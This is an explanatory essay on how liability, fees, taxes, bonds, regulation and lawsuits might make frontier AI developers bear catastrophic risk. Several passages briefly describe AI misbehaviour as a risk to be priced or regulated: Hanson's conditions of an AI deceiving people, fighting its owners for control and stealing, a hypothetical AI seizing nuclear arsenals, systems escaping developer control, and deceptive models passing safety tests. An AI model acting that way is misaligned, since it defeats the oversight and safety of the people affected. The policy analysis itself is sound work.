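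He doesn't expect courts to make the change. State legislatures could abolish the recklessness requirement, but he told Filan that statutes making it easier to sue almost never pass. He hopes that alarm about AI will eventually make his plan look moderate compared with a ban.

Weil is still pursuing the idea. Harvard (2026) announced a talk in February where he was to present strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages as a single plan. A revised version of his paper is due in 2027 as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, according to Ramakrishnan. Weil also helped design a more modest Rhode Island bill, SB 358, under which a developer could be liable when its system does something that would be a tort if a person did it. The bill would apply if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the system intended or could have foreseen that behaviour. This would help a victim of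 identity theft by an AI agent, but it would not charge developers for the risk of extinction.

A $20 million award for a $100,000 injury would also be a windfall for the participant. The scheme needs victims to sue, but much smaller sums would encourage them to do so. Weil suggests putting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

### Hanson's formula

In *Foom Liability*, the economist Robin Hanson (2023) had already proposed charging extra for near misses, a method that would not require estimating the chance of a catastrophe. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario where an AI system improves itself very rapidly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, but he wanted a policy that would cost little if the risk is low and help a lot if it is high.

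He notes that the scenario requires many unusual things to happen together. There should therefore be many more accidents in which only some of them happen, and the law could charge more for an accident the closer it came to the full scenario. His formula is:

D = (M + H) × Fⁿ

D is what the owner of the system must pay and H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum and F is a multiplier greater than 1, and the legislature would choose both. The exponent n is how many of the following eight conditions contributed to the harm:

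- The system was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could perform a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owners monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property from people other than its owners.

Suppose M is $10 million and F is 3. In the clinical trial, H is also $10 million. If a court found that the system's agency, its deception and negligent monitoring had contributed, the company would owe $20 million × 3³, or $540 million. If all eight conditions had contributed, it would owe about $131 billion.

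Because of M, an accident that came very close to disaster would be expensive even if it did little harm. A reply to Hanson, also called *Foom Liability*, describes a hypothetical AI system that gains apparent control of several nuclear arsenals before people shut it down, with no clear harm to anyone innocent. It proposes a penalty of around $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten. But as one commenter objected, liability is for harm, so a claimant who has suffered none has nothing to sue for. A legislature would probably have to create a penalty for such events, payable to the state.

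Hanson's formula seems easier to apply than Weil's, but much of the uncertainty remains. Weil objects that many of the conditions are matters of degree and that Hanson has no good reason to weight them equally. With F at 3, a finding that OpenAI's monitoring was negligent would triple its bill for the July break-in. The formula also leaves out how rare near misses are. If one deployment in ten produces a near miss, the legislature would have to allow for that when choosing M and F.

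Its main advantage is that a developer could work out roughly what each kind of failure would cost. If a developer knew that deception would triple its damages, it would have a clear reason to test for deception. The numbers would still be arbitrary, but developers could plan around them better than around a jury's estimate of the chance of extinction.

Hanson would also require insurance, and would pay most of the extra money to a much broader group than the victims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers in the foom scenario, said he could see the rule helping if it were enforced worldwide. According to the reply, liability would provide perhaps a tenth of the ideal incentive, and would probably work mainly on overconfident developers that still respond to the threat of paying for medium-sized accidents.

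### A fee for each training run

Trout proposes charging developers before anything goes wrong. The government would agree to cover the damage from AI disasters that no private insurer could cover. In return, each developer above a size threshold would have to pay a fee for every training run. If experts estimated that a run had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $2 billion.

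The fee would depend on effective compute, which is the number of operations in the training run multiplied by a factor for how efficient training methods have become. This would keep a developer from avoiding the fee just by finding a more efficient method.

A government agency would estimate how much damage each type of disaster would do. Every year or so, it would survey experts, most of them independent but some from the developers, on how likely each type is. A developer that hadn't taken part in the last survey couldn't train a new frontier model.

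Experts have no obvious reason to think hard about such questions, and those who work for developers have a reason to understate the danger. Trout therefore proposes using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the other experts will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

In this example, the agency wants to know whether a training run of a certain size carries more than a 0.1% risk of a particular disaster. The score is the natural logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share.

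| Answer | Share the experts predicted | Share who gave it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0.1% | 20% | 40% | +0.69 |
| 0.1% or less | 80% | 60% | −0.29 |

An expert has a reason to answer honestly because her own opinion is evidence of what others think. If she has seen a worrying test result, she will suspect that other experts have seen similar ones. She therefore expects "more than 0.1%" to be a more common answer than the group as a whole predicts, so she expects that answer to score best. This works only if she believes that enough of the others will also answer honestly.

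A developer could still gain far more from a lower fee than from a high score. Trout proposes either making the payments for high scores very large or leaving a developer's answers out when calculating its own fee. If its answers affect only its competitors' fees, it has no reason to understate the risk unless the developers collude, which he would punish with heavy fines. But it might exaggerate the risk to make its competitors pay more. Making independent experts a large majority of the respondents would limit the damage from either kind of lie.

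The method also rewards sincerity rather than accuracy, so if most experts share a mistaken belief, they can all score well. The organisers of a survey about next year's weather could eventually check the answers, but no one will ever observe whether a training run carried a 0.2% risk. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing, though he says the studies so far are consistent with the theory.

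The fee's most serious weakness is how it rewards care. Trout criticises the government's old indemnity fees for nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, so an operator paid the same however safely it ran the plant. A fee based only on effective compute would repeat the mistake. It would discourage large training runs, but for the same compute, a developer that spent $100 million on safeguards would owe as much as one that spent nothing. To reward safeguards, the survey would have to cover each developer separately, and outside experts would need to know how its safeguards worked.

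### Using the fees for safety research

Trout would use some of the money for safety research. He proposes quadratic financing, in which developers choose projects and the government adds money according to how many contribute. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions.

Suppose five developers each give $2 million to a project that tests for hidden goals. The formula sets the project's total funding at $50 million, so the government adds $40 million to their $10 million. If a single developer gives the $10 million, the formula sets the total at $10 million and the government adds nothing. The system puts public money into research that several developers find useful. A company could cheat by posing as five contributors, so the government would have to check who was really paying.

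Weil's safety fund would have no money until a court awarded punitive damages, whereas Trout's would have money as soon as developers started paying the fee. The earlier funding is an important advantage if the research takes years.

### Risk taxes and bonds

The government's promise to cover the damage is worth nothing in an extinction-level disaster, so Trout's fee is in effect a tax on risk, as he notes. A plain risk tax would drop the promise and the survey. The legislature would set a charge for each unit of computing power, or for each dangerous ability a model turned out to have.

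Weil, who used to campaign for a carbon tax, thinks a tax suits climate change better than AI. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage wherever it comes from, and officials can measure tonnes, but two training runs of the same size can carry very different risks. Suppose a careful developer's run has a 0.1% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe and a careless developer's has a 0.3% risk. A tax based on the average risk would charge each of them $2 billion. The careful developer would pay $1 billion too much, the careless one would pay $1 billion too little, and neither could lower its tax by becoming safer.

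Weil also argues that if regulators could measure a model's risk accurately before its release, they could simply decide whether to allow it. But he concedes that a price is useful even then, because officials may know the risk without knowing how valuable the model is. Even a crude tax limits dangerous activity, because a developer facing a $2 billion tax will train a model it expects to earn $10 billion from, but not one it expects to earn $1 billion from.

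A charge in advance also can't go partly unpaid, because a developer that doesn't pay it in full can't train. If the risk is very high, the charge works like a ban. At the 10% risk in Tan's example of a race, the expected harm from a $10 trillion catastrophe is $1 trillion, which equals the winner's prize, so nobody would launch if charged that amount. But a government that taxed only its own developers could drive the work abroad.

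A bond is a deposit that the developer gets back if it meets certain conditions. The developer would hand over, say, $20 billion before training and lose some or all of it if its model caused serious harm. The money would be safe from other creditors and from managers who wanted to spend it, so a court could be sure of collecting even the $20 billion award in the one-in-ten case. Texas's bonds for oil wells worked similarly.

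But a developer that already has $20 billion would lose it in a catastrophe with or without a bond, so the threat of forfeiting the bond doesn't add any deterrence for the worst case. The cost of tying up the money does still affect the developer's decision. If it could have earned 5 percentage points more elsewhere, a $20 billion bond costs it $1 billion a year. The government could use that cost to encourage safety research by returning the bond only once independent tests had ruled out specified dangers. The sooner a developer found a good test, the sooner it would get its money back. It would be difficult, though, to choose tests that a deceptive model couldn't pass.

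### Choosing between the charges

The choice depends mainly on whether near misses are likely and how well anyone can estimate the risk beforehand.

| Charge | What someone must know | Who estimates it | When the company pays | If the first accident is the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's punitive damages | The catastrophic risk, the chance of a near miss, and how far the same precautions prevent both | A jury, with expert witnesses | After a near miss and a lawsuit | No charge |
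| Hanson's formula | Which of eight conditions contributed to the harm | A court, using multipliers set by the legislature | After a near miss and a lawsuit | No charge |
| Trout's fee | The chance and cost of each type of disaster | Surveyed experts and an agency | Before each training run | The company has already paid |
| Plain risk tax | The average risk for each unit of computing power or dangerous ability | The legislature or an agency | Before training or release | The company has already paid |
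| Bond | Which failures or tests decide who keeps the deposit | An agency | It deposits money before training and may lose it later | Only the cost of tying up the money |

If a catastrophe comes without earlier warnings, only a fee or tax makes the developer pay for the risk itself. These charges also avoid the limit on punitive damages and don't reward a developer for hiding accidents. Trout's fee is better than a flat tax if experts can tell careful developers from careless ones; otherwise, the tax works nearly as well and is simpler to run.

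A near miss can provide evidence that no survey can, so a legislature could use it to correct the fee. Suppose a developer paid $2 billion because experts thought its training run carried a 0.2% risk, and a near miss then led investigators to internal tests that indicated a 1% risk. The fee should have been $10 billion, so the developer would owe the remaining $8 billion. If it expected investigators to find such tests only half the time, it would have to owe twice the shortfall, $16 billion, to remove the incentive to hide them.

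## Whether liability can replace rules, licences and court orders to stop

A government that charges developers before each training run needs an agency to estimate the risk and the power to stop anyone who hasn't paid. It could use the same agency and the same power to set safety rules, or to decide which models a company may train at all. Shavell compared regulation with liability in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He thought the choice depended on four things:

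- Who knows more about the risk and how to reduce it. If the company does, liability is better, because the company chooses its own precautions.
- Whether the company could pay for the harm. If it couldn't, the threat of damages is too weak.
- Whether the company might escape a lawsuit, for instance because victims can't trace the harm to it. If so, the threat is again too weak.
- What each system costs to run. Courts deal only with accidents that happen, whereas inspectors also have to check companies that would never have had one.

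The table applies these tests to frontier AI.

| Test | Ordinary harm, such as a $2 million hack | A catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | The developer, which favours liability | Nobody knows enough, but governments know more about some weapons |
| Can the developer pay? | A large one can, but a start-up may not | No, which favours regulation |
| Can it escape a lawsuit? | Sometimes, if nobody can trace the agent | Often, and always if no courts survive |
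| Which is cheaper to run? | Usually liability | Probably regulation, because there are few developers |

A developer knows how it trained its model and what its tests showed, so it can often find a cheaper precaution than an official would prescribe. Weil adds that developers who expected to pay for the harm they cause would probably follow the most obviously worthwhile rules anyway. But this applies only to harm they could afford to pay for.

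Governments sometimes know more than developers do. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell wants scientists at the US national laboratories to test whether models could help people make biological or nuclear weapons. Some of what those scientists know is secret, so a developer could not easily run the same tests. A regulator can also compare results from several developers, who don't normally see one another's results.

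The cost of running each system depends on how many companies there are. In the earlier example, the agents of 100,000 businesses together cause 50 accidents a year, each doing $200,000 of harm. Inspecting every business for $1,000 would cost $100 million a year and prevent at most $10 million of harm. Suppose instead that examining five frontier developers costs $250 million a year, and that together they run a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Those inspections are worth their cost if they cut the risk by more than a quarter.

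But a regulator still has to know what to require. For arbitrarily capable AI, Weil thinks only a worldwide ban on models above a certain capability level would be enough.

### Setting a price for harm or forbidding it

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways for the law to protect people. Under a liability rule, anyone may damage what belongs to you if they pay a price that a court sets. Under a property rule, they need your consent first, at a price you accept. Strict liability is a liability rule, since it lets a developer risk other people's lives and property as long as the developer pays for the harm.

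In 1970 New York's highest court had to choose between ordering a cement plant to stop spreading dust over its neighbours' property and making it pay for the damage. The plant had cost more than $45 million, while a trial judge had put the neighbours' permanent losses at $185,000. An order to stop would have let any one of the neighbours close the plant or demand a very large sum to let it run. The court let the plant continue provided it paid for the damage.

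Charging a price for harm makes sense for dust, but neither a price nor a consent requirement works well for a catastrophe that might kill everyone. A court couldn't collect the price afterwards, and a developer couldn't get consent beforehand from 8 billion people, any one of whom could stop the project by refusing. A licence is a practical compromise in which a government gives or withholds consent on the public's behalf.

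In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal economist Robert Cooter argued that prices work better when officials can measure the harm but don't know the right precautions, and that prohibitions work better when officials know which conduct is acceptable but can't measure the harm. Some conduct in AI fits the case for prohibition. For example, officials don't need to estimate the harm of extinction to forbid testing a hacking model on a computer that might be connected to the internet.

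Whether to train a more capable model is a harder question, because officials know neither the harm nor the right precautions. Suppose they charge $2 billion for a training run whose true expected harm is $10 billion. A developer that expects to earn $5 billion goes ahead, and society loses $5 billion on average. If the true expected harm is only $1 billion, a ban would cost society $4 billion. The two mistakes look similar in size, but a government can reverse only the ban when it learns more, because the harm from training could be extinction.

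American law has protected a species in this way. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it threatened the snail darter, a small fish. The Endangered Species Act forbade federal agencies to wipe out a species, so the judges refused to weigh the fish against the money already spent. Congress exempted the dam the following year. Courts will enforce an absolute prohibition if a legislature has written one, but the legislature can later lift it.

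### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

No American statute forbids a company to build AI that might destroy humanity, so four nonprofits are seeking a court order. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to bar further development of products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

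The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs obtain orders against unlawful business practices but not damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence across the board;
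- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The fourth practice is the easiest to challenge because hacking is already illegal, though the companies will say they never intended it. The first two are much harder, since the plaintiffs have to find a law that self-improvement or superintelligence breaks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's health, safety or property.

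The companies may also argue that the nonprofits have no right to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups claim to have diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the threat. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the companies' objection may well fail.

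The bigger obstacle is probably the breadth of the order the plaintiffs want. Courts usually forbid only as much as they must to stop the unlawful conduct. If the problem is hacking during tests, a judge could order better isolation and let training continue. To justify a complete halt, the plaintiffs would need strong evidence that the next models are likely to cause a catastrophe.

The plaintiffs' best evidence comes from the defendants. The complaint quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. The estimate is for AI as a whole, so a judge would have to decide how much of the risk comes from these five companies' next models. By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

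As Calabresi and Melamed's distinction helps to explain, whoever wins a court order can usually agree to give it up. Even if the nonprofits won, the companies could offer them a settlement, and four organisations would then in effect be deciding what risk everyone else should accept. Elected officials have a better claim to make that decision.

State governments have asked for narrower orders. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Such orders would turn judges into licensing authorities. A judge could appoint an expert, but would still have to decide what counts as aligned, which researchers disagree about.

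### The American dispute over liability and regulation

The Trump administration argued throughout the autumn that liability made new rules unnecessary. Stanciuc reports that Bessent told Congress in September that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, agreed that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Trump said that the government already had enough power to regulate and prosecute technology companies.

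This argument is weakest where it relies on existing law. Bessent describes creators as liable for what they build, which sounds like strict liability, but under present law most victims would have to prove carelessness, and some might have no claim. Eastland reports that legal experts doubt that current cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough. Weil wants legislatures to set the liability rules in advance because courts may develop them too slowly, so his case for liability gives little support to an administration that opposes new legislation.

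Bessent also accused the AI companies of wanting a "liability shield". According to Pringle, Amodei had called for slower development, with government support for international coordination and legally binding safety standards. Sam Altman had said it would be "insane" for governments not to put guardrails around the technology. Neither request was for immunity. But Bessent's suspicion had some basis, since OpenAI had supported the Illinois immunity bill, and safety standards can become a shield if companies that obey them don't have to pay damages.

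Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, replied that liability is no argument against regulation. Other industries are subject to both. Airlines pay for crashes and also have to follow maintenance rules, and few passengers would want to give up either.

Paul Ohm, a Georgetown professor, also saw no need to choose. Roll Call reports that he told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices could already hold AI companies to account. He praised judges' ability to adapt old principles to new situations, but urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. At the same hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, recommended compulsory evaluations during development and internal use. He also wanted developers to preserve records of their agents'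 reasoning. This regulation would strengthen liability too, because the records would help victims prove causation.

Senate negotiators were meanwhile discussing a bill that combined both approaches. It would have created a duty of care requiring developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also have let the government block the release of unsafe models and let developers challenge its decisions in federal court. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary could also have demanded proof of reasonable precautions and sent government auditors to test the models.

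The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks, such as the use of a model to design biological weapons. If those laws included tort law, victims of an attack with such weapons could have lost their claims when the federal government gained the power to prevent one. A duty of care would not have replaced those claims, because only the commerce secretary could have enforced it.

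*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the senators also disagreed over who should run the safety tests. By late September the talks had stalled, and Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the responsible committee, said it could not take up a bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

The Democrats won control of Congress in that election. By early December there were three substantial bills on frontier AI, described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the strictest in this respect, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Unlike the September draft, none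 of the bills would override stronger state laws. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules, so any of them might need a two-thirds majority in both houses to pass over his veto.

The administration has also gone somewhat beyond liability. In October its new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. It has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues think Schiff's licensing system would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

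### Liability at the centre or in the gaps

Weil wants liability to be the centre of AI policy, with regulation filling the gaps. Van der Merwe and colleagues instead see tort law as one tool among several, which matters most while proper regulation is missing.

Weil's best argument is that uniform rules don't account for differences between companies. Suppose a rule makes two developers each spend $5 million on the same test. The test cuts the expected harm from the first developer's model by $10 million, but from the second's by only $2 million. The rule costs $10 million and prevents $12 million of harm, a net gain of $2 million. Under strict liability, only the first developer would run the test, and the net gain would be $5 million. A regulator could do as well only if it knew both developers' risks.

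Weil expects juries to have better information than regulators, which is an advantage after a survivable accident. But if the first serious failure kills everyone, there will be no jury to make an estimate, so even a poor estimate from a regulator is better.

The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Weil admits that his plan for compulsory insurance is partly regulation. The insurer would in effect license developers, so the disagreement is largely about whether an insurer or an agency should do it.

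An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has a reason to be careful that an official lacks. But an insurer that had sold $2 billion of cover would have hardly any more reason to prevent a $1 trillion accident than a $2 billion one. An agency at least answers to the public, which would bear the rest of the loss. Weil's approach therefore seems right for accidents that developers and insurers can pay for, but regulation seems better for larger ones.

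### Rivals, foreign developers and governments

Rules have one clear advantage over liability when companies are racing to release models. If every developer must spend three months on the same tests, none falls behind by testing. Liability lets each developer decide how long to test, so the company most confident in its own model is likely to release first.

Companies could agree to slow down, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Bot Mutiny mentions a lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division illegally agreed to slow AI development. Weil suggests that exemptions from competition law may be necessary. A compulsory rule avoids the problem, because companies that merely obey the same law have not made an agreement.

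Liability also doesn't cover harm that one company causes by making its rivals hurry. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and begin to catch up, and OpenAI responds by releasing a system too early. If OpenAI's system then hurts someone, no court would hold Meta responsible. He thinks this gap may justify regulating the release of open models directly.

American courts can seize a foreign developer's assets in the United States, but a developer that gives its model away from abroad may have none there. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce each other's tort judgments, though he doubts it is feasible. Domestic licences are also weak against foreign developers, because barring a model from one country's market doesn't stop it from causing a pandemic that starts somewhere else. Only an international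 agreement could limit the risk at its source.

Making a developer liable for stolen weights gives it a reason to improve its security, but Weil accepts that a private company may be unable to keep out spies from a determined foreign state. He would add security rules and direct government help.

Liability is even weaker if a government develops the AI itself. People can sue the US government only in cases where it has agreed to be sued. In 1972 the Supreme Court rejected a claim for damage from the sonic boom of military planes, because the statute that allows such suits does not permit strict liability, even for an unusually dangerous activity. The statute also rules out punitive damages, so Weil's charge after a near miss would not apply.

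A company working for the government may share some of this protection. In 1988 the Supreme Court gave military suppliers a defence against claims over defects in designs that the government had approved in reasonable detail. Regulation works badly here too, because one part of the government would have to stop another, perhaps over a secret military project. Weil notes that nationalisation would weaken most kinds of regulation as well as liability.

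### Whether obeying the rules should be a defence

If a country has both safety rules and strict liability, companies will argue that following the rules should protect them from paying damages. Shavell (1984) disagreed, because a rule has to suit many companies at once. If following it were enough to avoid damages, a company whose activity is unusually dangerous would have no reason to do more than the rule requires.

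A complete defence would also remove the reward for safety research that distinguishes strict liability from negligence. A developer that had run the required tests would not reduce its liability by looking for better ones.

The case for a defence is stronger when officials have examined the particular product. In 2008 the US Supreme Court barred most state claims against makers of medical devices that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's most thorough review. The next year it refused a drug maker the same protection, partly because manufacturers know more about their drugs than the agency does. The reasoning in the drug case fits AI well, at least until a regulator can examine a model as thoroughly as its developer can.

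A legislature could protect companies that obey the rules from punitive damages but still make them compensate victims. Developers would then have some reward for complying. But the protection would also remove the charge for catastrophic risk that Weil would impose through punitive damages, so the legislature would have to collect it in another way, such as a fee before training.

### What criminal liability would add

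Calabresi and Melamed explained why a thief has to do more than pay for what he took. If payment were enough, anyone could turn a property rule into a liability rule by stealing first and paying later. A ban on dangerous training runs has the same weakness if its only penalty is a fine the developer can easily afford.

A company can treat an executive's damages as a business expense more easily than a prison sentence, because the company or its insurer can often pay the damages but nobody can serve the sentence for the executive. Florida's civil suit names Altman personally and alleges that he and OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. If Florida won, Altman would face only a civil judgment.

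Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, and an autonomous agent can break the law without anyone having one. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp describes how an agent can hire people through a job platform, each of whom may do a harmless-looking part of a crime without knowing about the rest. The user may have asked for something legal, and the developer may not have foreseen what the agent would do. Krook proposes strict-liability criminal offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks, along with duties on how those developers govern themselves.

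American food law already comes close to this. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to do so, not that he intended to break the law. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. He was fined $250, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two executives of an egg company whose eggs had spread salmonella.

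Applying that rule to every harmful act by an AI agent would be a mistake. An executive who might go to prison for any serious accident would have a strong reason to hide accidents, and talented people who worry about safety might refuse the job. It would also seem unfair to imprison someone for an accident that nobody knew how to prevent.

It makes more sense to punish acts an executive can clearly avoid, such as training a model without a required licence, lying to an inspector or concealing a break-in. Prosecutors could bring those cases while the courts still functioned, and wouldn't have to show that the model had hurt anyone. The threat would also apply to a leader whose company was rich enough to ignore a fine.
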